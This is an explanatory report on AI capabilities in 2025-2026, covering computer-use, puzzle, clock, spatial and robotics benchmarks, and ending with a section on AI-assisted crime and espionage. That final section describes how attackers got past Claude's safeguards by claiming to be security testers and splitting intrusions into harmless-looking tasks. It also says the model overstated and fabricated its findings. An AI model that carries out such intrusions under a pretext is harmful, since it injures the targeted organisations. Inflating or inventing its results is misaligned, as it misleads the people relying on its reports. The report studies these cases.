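Systems that made only one attempt passed the 72.36% baseline in early 2026. A Lenovo agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.5% in February with the help of code. Without a scaffold or a code tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 just missed the baseline in March with 72.1%, while Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and the specialised model Holo3 scored 80.4% in April. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.4 at 75.0%. In the official results by August, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the best agent with a code tool scored 90.2%.

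XLANG Lab still used the students' score from the original test, although clearer instructions and fairer scoring would probably have helped people too. If the revision had added ten points to the students' score, models would have passed it a few months later than they did, but Fable 5 would still be ahead. By the calculation above, Fable 5 must have solved at least 70% of the tasks that depend more on the screen. Models had therefore become good at doing short screen tasks as well as at avoiding them.

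*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to see where in each task agents went wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Models still misclicked and took irrelevant actions.

### A day's paperwork instead of a two-minute edit

XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a much harder test in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the first test. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim through an old web portal. It must read the company's rules, match receipts to bank records, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives. It must also notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting.

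Two people completed each task during quality checks, so the tasks are possible, but this is not a human baseline like the students' 72%.

The benchmark checks an average of 27 points per task and produces two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which every check passes, while the partial score gives credit for each check. If the checks in a task count equally, an agent that passes 26 out of 27 gets 96% partial credit but has not completed the task. Steel.dev, which tracks results, lists the later scores in this table:

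| System | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1's run, so the model's lead is uncertain. The score that gives partial credit is also easy to confuse with the share of tasks completed. Cross called Sai's 73% partial-credit score a success rate and inferred that Sai could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help, but it completed little more than a quarter. An expense claim with the wrong amount is of very little use, even if it earns partial credit.

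*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, and not checking their work, rather than to misclicks. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The best models in June completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but none of those longer than 163 minutes.

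Cost was another obstacle. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task, not counting the cost of checking the work. Sai cost $15.70 per run, or about $56 per completed task.

Speed had improved more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation and earned a partial score of 72.6%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes. Both times are shorter than the human median of 1.6 hours, although they include tasks the models did not complete.

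The tasks in the first OSWorld were therefore easier than the computer work people hoped they represented. Agents largely learned to find and click the right things on a screen, but they still could not reliably finish an hour or two of office work. Much of the remaining difficulty was with memory, judgement and checking, and would also affect an agent that worked through an API.

Some real websites also blocked XLANG Lab's agents during the 2025 revision or demanded a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids this problem by running its own copies of email, banking and other sites, so its scores do not show whether a real bank would let an agent log in.

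## Visual puzzles, clocks and distances

Computer screens are flat and full of words, which suits language models, but the frontier models of 2025 did far worse than people on other visual material, such as coloured-grid puzzles, analogue clocks and videos of ordinary rooms.

### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 as a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, the grid puzzles in the jaggedness example. In both, the solver infers a rule from a few example pairs and applies it to a new grid. The solver gets at most two attempts per grid (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

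*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle whose grid contains several shapes with holes in them and a key made of small coloured rectangles that also have holes. For example, the rectangle with one hole might be blue and the one with two holes red. By comparing the example pairs, a solver can see that the shapes take their colours from the key. It is harder to see that a shape's number of holes decides its colour, regardless of its size, outline or position. The solver then counts the holes in each new shape and colours it to match. The rectangles act as symbols whose meaning exists only inside this puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues found that leading AI systems had great trouble with such symbols.

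ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, tested candidate puzzles on 407 volunteers from many occupations. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize kept a puzzle for its evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. This rule is the basis for the statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, though the volunteers solved only 66% of the grids they attempted.

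OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, although it had solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues regard any score below 5% as noise. By early December, according to ARC Prize (2025), several systems were well above that. The last column divides the cost per puzzle by the score:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
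| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |

The software from Poetiq, an AI company, has Gemini propose, test and revise its solutions, as the systems in the programming contests did. It tests each proposed rule on the puzzle's example pairs, because a rule that fails on them must be wrong. The extra attempts raised Gemini's score by 23 points but made each solved puzzle about 22 times as expensive.

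By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results table, far above the typical volunteer.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, find that it stops at a certain colour, and later discover that the block has to reach a particular place. Each game has several levels, and in later ones the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

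*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which rewards players for needing few actions. For each level a model completes:

level score = (actions people needed / actions the model needed)²

If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished every level, so only some people could solve each game. The number of actions "people needed" is roughly the median among players who completed the level, which excludes players who got stuck.

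At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that completed only the introductory level of every game, as efficiently as people, would have scored about 6.7%. These models therefore either failed most of the introductory levels or needed several times as many actions as people.

### What the setups changed

On ARC Prize's standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026; *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's results table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with Anthropic's own features switched on. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the setup.

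On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, which had already helped the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup. On the adapted setup, all six were above 96%, even with reasoning effort set to "none", so more reasoning about each move made almost no difference once the model could keep track of its earlier work.

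Much of the gap between setups therefore reflects memory, and is weak evidence about whether the model can discover rules. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them. It is also closer to what a customer can use. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to give every company's model the same interface, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage without special support.

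Some other setups gave models much more specific help. In early 2026, researchers built software with strategies for a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The software contained some of its designers' understanding of the games, whereas preserving a model's reasoning adds no knowledge of how to play.

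With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

### Reading a clock

ClockBench, a 2025 test by Alek Safar, has 180 clocks in 36 designs. Some have Roman numerals, mirrored faces or only an hour hand, and some show impossible times that the reader has to reject. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, five people averaged 89.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3%, GPT-5 scored 8.4% and Grok 4 scored 0.7%.

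The models' mistakes were also much larger. People's median error was 3 minutes, the best model's was an hour, and the worst models' was about three hours. Random guessing would also give a median error of three hours, because its errors on a 12-hour dial would be spread evenly between zero and six hours. The models' difficulty was in reading the hands, since when they did read a clock correctly, they almost always gave correct answers to follow-up questions about adding time or changing time zones.

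More reasoning didn't improve the scores on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a later results page. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in the version that reasons before answering. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%.

Researchers have found several reasons why models misread clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisements usually set watches to that time. In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels but often fail when they have to extend its line to reach them. This makes the short hour hand harder to read than the minute hand, and misreading it produces a much larger error in the time.

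In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) tested whether training solves the problem. They measured GPT-4.1's average error on ordinary clocks, clocks with warped faces, and clocks with thin, arrow-tipped hands. They then fine-tuned the model on 300 images of each kind and measured its error again on new images.

| Type of clock | Average error before | Average error after |
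|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Warped face | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Thin, arrow-tipped hands | 62 minutes | 48 minutes |

The model confused one hand with another on about a third of the clocks with altered hands. Fu and colleagues think it had learned to tell the hands apart by their thickness. When they showed the model a single thin hand, it judged the hand's direction almost as well as with a normal one.

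Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the best model read 50.6% of ClockBench's clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4. Models have probably improved since. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a November paper on generating pictures of clocks, used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the generated clocks. That choice suggests some confidence in the models' ability to read clocks, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

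### Distance, direction and layout

VSI-Bench tests whether a model can understand a room from a video. For *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices and factories. Some questions ask for a measurement, such as the height of a stool. Others ask which of several objects is closest to the door, or which way to turn on a route through the room.

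Numerical answers earn partial credit. An answer's score is the share of ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, that its error falls below. If a stool is 50 cm high and the model answers 61 cm, the error is 22%. That is below six of the limits, so the answer scores 60%.

People averaged 79%, 33 points more than the best model. They scored at least 94% on questions about layout and the order in which objects appeared, but only about 46% to 60% on measurements, where models came much closer. By August 2025 GPT-5 had caught up with people on measurements and beat them at estimating the sizes of objects and rooms, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025). GPT-5 was still worse than people at imagining a scene from another position.

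Yang and colleagues examined 163 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers and attributed about 71% to errors in spatial reasoning. In one video, the camera panned right from a bed to a window. Asked about a route from the door to the bed and then to the window, the model said to turn right, but a person walking that route would have to turn left. The model had described the camera's movement instead of working out where things were in the room.

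A harder test, *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025), covers streets, sports and robots as well as rooms. On its multiple-choice questions, people scored 96.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.0% and GPT-5 36.8%, while random guessing would score 24.1%. If Gemini guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 18% of the answers. The most common mistakes were about simple relations such as near and far or in front and behind. Models did worst at predicting what would happen under a new condition, where GPT-5 scored 28.1% and people 94.2%. They often understood the video but failed to apply the condition to it.

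Models still had difficulty in 2026 predicting how a change would affect a scene. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows a model several views of a room, describes a change, and asks about the result. People scored 87.2%. The best model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, though the tests left out the strongest models of that autumn. Gemini scored 67% on questions about the room as shown, but 45% on questions about the room after a change to a single object. Models were better at identifying which objects would move together, such as a book and the cup resting on it. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 80% on those questions and 53% on questions about direction.

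In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November on 125 on-screen puzzles, a new kind of CAPTCHA solved with clicks and drags. In one, the solver moves a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, taking 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. GPT-6 Astra was weakest at following or predicting movement over time, where it scored 52.0% and people scored 94.7%. The strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screenshot, sometimes even when it showed the result of their own last move.

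### Missing ability or missing practice

In December 2025 ARC Prize argued that AI reasoning was tied to what a model already knew. Models could do well in a field if they had enough background knowledge and an automatic check on their answers, whereas people can reason about things they know nothing about. On this view, models struggled with puzzles and unfamiliar spaces because they lacked that ability. Alternatively, developers may not have trained them on such inputs.

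The speed of progress on the puzzles suggests that models have no lasting inability to solve them. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, they rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. However, training on large numbers of similar puzzles could also explain these gains. ARC Prize found signs of such training in Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as rows of numbers. Its reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although nobody had told it the colour code. ARC Prize could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate, or how much it helped.

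ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for because its private games were deliberately made different from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of other small games, but to succeed on the private ones, the model would have to apply that practice to new rules. The 2026 scores are therefore good evidence of an ability to learn unfamiliar games, though ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most new situations in the world.

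Progress on judging space was slower. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) gave models from both years the same 500 questions about 20 scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, got 74.2% right and GPT-6 Astra got 71.8%. On the distance questions alone, they scored 33.3% and 27.4%, a difference of about five questions. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5, which scored 65.8% overall and 17.9% on distance, but neither gain was close to the jump on the ARC puzzles.

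Training on spatial tasks can improve a model's spatial skills. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 correct solutions to puzzles like theirs, and its score on the puzzles rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. It also gained 9.9 points on VSI-Bench, which uses videos of real rooms that look nothing like the puzzles. Li and colleagues raised another small model from 34.0% to 65.7% on their own test, above every model without that training, with average gains on six other tests. Earlier attempts had transferred badly. Three models with special spatial training or design did no better on MMSI-Video-Bench than the models they were built from, and two did worse. What a model learns therefore seems to depend heavily on its training examples.

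The two readings are partly compatible. Training fixed many of these failures, which suggests that the models of 2025 lacked practice. But people can read a clock with unusual hands the first time they see one, while GPT-4.1 was still 48 minutes off after 300 examples. Needing that much practice is itself a weakness, especially in tasks for which nobody has prepared examples.

Models may fail at ARC-AGI-3 because they can't work out the rules or because they can't make sense of the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games, cleared every level. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the format, because the public games are easier and some of the spatial logic was lost in the rewriting. But it fits the results from late 2026, when GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most of the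 successful players and still failed a quarter of the spatial puzzles that people solve in half a minute. By then, the best models had more trouble understanding what was in the picture than reasoning about unfamiliar rules.

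## Robot manipulation

Several companies released videos in 2025 of robots tidying kitchens and putting away groceries. The videos showed that robots could do these tasks at least once, but robots were far less dependable in repeated trials that counted failures.

### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web what a plate looks like and where dirty plates go. They then train it on demonstrations that people record by steering a robot through a task, for example with a virtual-reality headset or a matching arm that they move by hand. At each moment in a recording, the model learns to predict the robot's next movements from the images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.

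*π0.5* (Black, Brown et al., 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts about one second of movement at a time. The robot it controls has two arms, wheels and an adjustable torso, and needs at least 18 numbers 50 times per second, or at least 900 numbers for each second of movement.

The model also breaks long tasks into subtasks. Given the command "clean the bedroom", it might write "pick up the pillow" and then choose movements for that subtask alone:

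p(subtask, movements) = p(subtask | images, command) × p(movements | images, subtask)

This lets the two halves learn from different material. Web data and spoken coaching help the model choose subtasks, while recordings from simpler robots help it move.

### Tokens and flow matching

One way to produce the 900 numbers is to have the model predict them as tokens, one after another, as it does with text. In the simplest version, each token stands for a small range of positions, such as an elbow angle between 30 and 31 degrees. Training is fast, but 900 predictions in a row take too long for a robot that has to react. Compression reduces the number of tokens, though the model still has to produce them one at a time.

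Flow matching produces the whole sequence together. In training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise:

mixture = τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The model learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, π0.5 starts with random numbers and adjusts all of them in ten steps. If a joint's random value is −0.4 and the right value is 0.8, each step adds about 0.12. Diffusion, a related method, also removes noise step by step.

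Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboArena* that models using compressed tokens outranked similar models using flow matching on tasks given as written instructions. Black and colleagues combined the two methods in π0.5, training it on tokens first and adding flow matching later so that the robot can move quickly.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A large model can understand a scene but may be too slow to correct a slipping grip. *Helix* describes how Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, divided the work between two networks. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A controller with about 80 million parameters combines its output with new images and adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes another model for humanoid robots with a similar division.

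Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds a planner that works on a longer timescale. The planner talks to the user, searches the web, divides the job into steps and decides when each step is complete. A separate vision-language-action model carries out steps such as packing a rain jacket. When the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash did the planning, 44.5% of subtasks failed. A planner trained for physical reasoning cut that to 22%, mainly because planning errors fell from 25.5% to 9%. The rest of the 22% came from failed movements (9%) and misjudging when a step was complete (4%).

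### What the developers measured in 2025

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes. The robot had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, with ten trials per task. The homes and objects were not in its training data, but it had trained on all three tasks. It could earn partial credit. In the dish task, it earned one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for getting that dish to the sink, so it would score 50% if it picked up all four but got none to the sink.

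*π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's summary of the paper, gives success rates for a simpler test in unfamiliar kitchens, where the robot had to put away one named object out of five. It succeeded 83% of the time with familiar kinds of object and 94% with unfamiliar kinds, such as a funnel or safety goggles. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first includes putting dishes in a sink and the second covers only putting objects in a drawer.

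Two further experiments in mock homes suggest that most of π0.5's remaining errors probably came from the robot's movements. A version that had trained in the test homes did about as well as the version that had not, so unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main problem. Having an expert choose the subtasks did not improve the results either.

Google's benchmark for Gemini Robotics 1.5 had 230 tasks across two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid. Some tests used skills that a robot had never been taught directly, such as when one kind of two-armed robot hung tools on a wall panel after training in which only the other kind had demonstrated this. On eight longer tasks, the full system, which includes a planner, often made about 80% progress, compared with at most 44% for the vision-language-action model alone. The report's discussion of these results does not give the number of trials per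 task.

Progress scores give partial credit, so 80% progress doesn't mean the robot completed 80% of its attempts. In one task, packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, the robot would score 75% if it forgot the stock cubes. Another task had nine steps. If each step failed 22% of the time and the robot never retried, it would complete about 11% of its attempts (0.78⁹), though retrying would raise that figure.

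Figure reports that robots running its Helix model picked up thousands of household items that were not in the training data. In a video, two humanoids put away unfamiliar groceries together, passing items to each other. This is evidence that the robots can sometimes do these tasks, but Figure gives no success rate or number of attempts, so it is unclear how often they succeed.

### Blind comparisons and the 12% figure

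Developers choose the tasks they test their models on, which can make the models look more capable than they are. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities chose the tasks and scenes. They ran two models one after the other from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. Several people worked on both RoboArena and π0.5, which is from the same family as the top-ranked model, but blind testing made favouritism harder.

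Atreya and colleagues collected 612 such comparisons of seven models. They then ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to the ranking from all the runs than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was. However, a ranking does not show whether any of the models is good, because the model that wins the most comparisons could still fail most tasks.

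*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Stanford's AI Index 2026 as reporting that robots succeed at only 12% of "real household tasks". The citation does not identify the test or the robots, and "real" may describe the chores rather than the machines. If the figure comes from BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household chores that held a public challenge in 2025, it measures the success of simulated robots in simulated homes, not physical robots. Because its origin is unclear, the figure is weak evidence about robots in people's homes.

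### New and practised tasks in late 2026

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It tested eight AI systems on physical robots in September and October 2026, using 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The systems had no practice on the specific tasks. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, such as stacking objects or handling cloth. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

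Training on demonstrations of the tasks made a large difference. In a second set of tests, five vision-language-action models each trained on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site on the same kind of robot. They then attempted each task 25 times, with five tasks per robot.

| Robot | π0.5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost single arm | 77.6% | 82.4% (GR00T N1.7) |
| Research-grade single arm | 84.0% | 84.0% (π0.5) |
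| Two arms | 93.6% | 93.6% (π0.5) |
| Walking humanoid | 0% | 0% (all models) |

A model from 2025 could therefore still lead on two of the four robots, given enough examples of the exact task. Its reliability is less certain. π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts on three of the two-armed tasks, but a robot that fails one time in nine would still succeed 25 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Other models learned some tasks perfectly and others not at all. On the research-grade arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker 88% of the time. The final movement was often the hardest part. MolmoAct2 got a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven.

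General-purpose models also did surprisingly well at controlling robots. In the tests without practice, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points more progress than the specialised models they were compared with, while Grok 4.7 averaged 7.5 points less. Knowledge learned outside robotics thus helped about as much on unfamiliar tasks as specialised training did, although both kinds of model usually failed to finish the tasks.

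Physical Intelligence has since made a new model, π0.7. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which it had no folding demonstrations. The model also matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

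### How robots compare with people

In the T-shirt test, experienced operators steering the same robot for the first time did about as well as π0.7. Most adults could fold nearly every shirt with their own hands, so part of the difficulty comes from the robot's body rather than the model controlling it.

Robots were also slow. Many of π0.5's trials in real homes took two to five minutes for jobs, such as putting a few dishes in a sink, that most people could do in well under a minute. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning in a November 2025 successor to raise the success rate and the amount of work done in a given time.

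Human hands are far more dexterous than the grippers on π0.5's robots, which close like a pair of tongs. Helix controls individual fingers, but Figure has not published trials showing how well it uses them.

Recovery from mistakes was uneven. When a bottle slipped from the humanoid's right hand in one of Google's tests, Gemini Robotics 1.5 detected that the bottle had landed near the left hand and switched hands. But π0.5 sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

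A human worker can usually go for hours without needing help. π0.5's longest cleaning runs lasted 10 to 15 minutes, too short to show how often a robot would need help during a full shift.

### Why physical skill is hard to train

Language models learn from text that people have already written, but someone has to record robot demonstrations in real time. π0.5 had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, and Helix had about 500 hours of demonstrations in total. To make up for the shortage, Black and colleagues took 97.6% of the examples in π0.5's first training stage from other sources, such as the web and other kinds of robot. Leaving out the web data lowered π0.5's success rate on unfamiliar objects from 94% to 74%, and leaving out recordings of stationary arms in various homes lowered it to 31%.

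Most of these robots also lack a sense of touch. π0.5 receives camera images and joint positions, but no readings from touch sensors. A person who feels a glass begin to slip tightens their grip, but π0.5 can detect the slip only through its cameras, and the robot's own arm may block their view. Black and colleagues report that the arm can also hide a spill the robot is wiping up.

Testing robots takes much longer than testing software, which an AI system can run and revise many times an hour. RoboColosseum's comparisons required 11,398 robot runs. If each took two minutes, the runs would take 380 hours, not counting the time to put the objects back. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators. It found that choosing the most informative pairs of models to compare could roughly halve the number of comparisons needed for a stable ranking.

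Google ran more than 90% of its development tests for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in simulation, after checking that different versions of the model ranked in the same order in simulation as on physical robots. It still needed physical robots to measure the final model's performance, because simulators only approximate friction, soft materials and how objects look.

Failures on physical robots can be expensive. Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing one model after a single attempt at a drawer task, and another after nine attempts with a microwave, because continuing was unsafe. Reinforcement learning, which contributed much to progress in programming, depends on large numbers of failed attempts. These cost almost nothing in programming, but a robot that pulls too hard can break the drawer or its own arm.

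## Crime and espionage with AI in 2025

Robots failed at most unfamiliar tasks in 2025, so they were of little use to criminals and spies. Language models were far more useful, and criminals and spies used them to write code, translate messages and break into computer networks. The tools they chose are evidence of which AI skills were already valuable outside the laboratory.

Most of this evidence comes from AI companies' reports on operations they detected on their own services. These reports can show that a use was possible, but not how common it was. The companies can't count the operations they missed, and they often can't see what users do with a model's output. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers may leave no trace with any of them. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)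 as notable and novel examples, not typical misuse.

Careless attackers are also easier to catch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Google's Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

### One criminal and 17 organisations

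Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data with Claude Code, a scaffold that lets Claude run commands and edit files. In about a month, the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

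Claude Code worked on almost every stage of the campaign, which drew on professional knowledge and persuasive writing as well as code. It searched thousands of internet-facing systems for weak ones, collected passwords and helped hide malware from security software. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note with exact financial figures and warnings about regulations in their industry.

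The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred techniques and a cover story about authorised security testing. Within those instructions, according to Anthropic, Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take.

Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. But it doesn't report how much the victims paid, so the profit is unknown. If all 17 organisations received a demand in the usual range, the demands totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. The ransom notes printed in the report are simulations, so outsiders can't judge the quality of the originals.

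### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) lists roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

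The group built software that divided each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several Claude agents. Most of the hacking tools were standard and open-source, and the group's own code mainly connected them to Claude. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Two examples show how the work was divided:

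| Stage | Claude's time | Human time | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to enter a network | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

If the shortest reviews were paired with the shortest runs, human work took up about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10% to 20% of the effort across the whole campaign.

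People chose the targets, decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and approved the use of stolen passwords on especially sensitive systems. These decisions took little time but determined the campaign's purpose and level of risk. The share of the work Claude did is therefore a poor measure of how much the group depended on its judgement.

The group's human operators needed to do only a small share of the work because Claude worked quickly and kept written records of what it found. At its peak, it made several requests a second. The records let the group resume a campaign days later or hand it to another team.

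Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Some passwords it reported stealing did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A password is easy to check, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes more knowledge.

### Outside doubts about the campaign

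Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the disclosure "a marketing stunt" (heise, *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw a political motive and told an alarmed US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own companies (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

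TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic reported that the operators had disguised their purpose and that Claude's work was often wrong, which partly answers his doubt.

Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly questioned how autonomous the campaign was. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, called it "a hybrid model" and thought existing automation could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, found details such as the false findings and the low success rate believable, but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor, considered the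 attacks trivial but found the AI's coordination of them alarming.

The doubts about autonomy are hard to settle because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted units of tactical work. It relied partly on the speed and number of requests, but ordinary scanning programs are fast too. Its reports of few successes and invented results are easier to believe because they make the campaign look less impressive.

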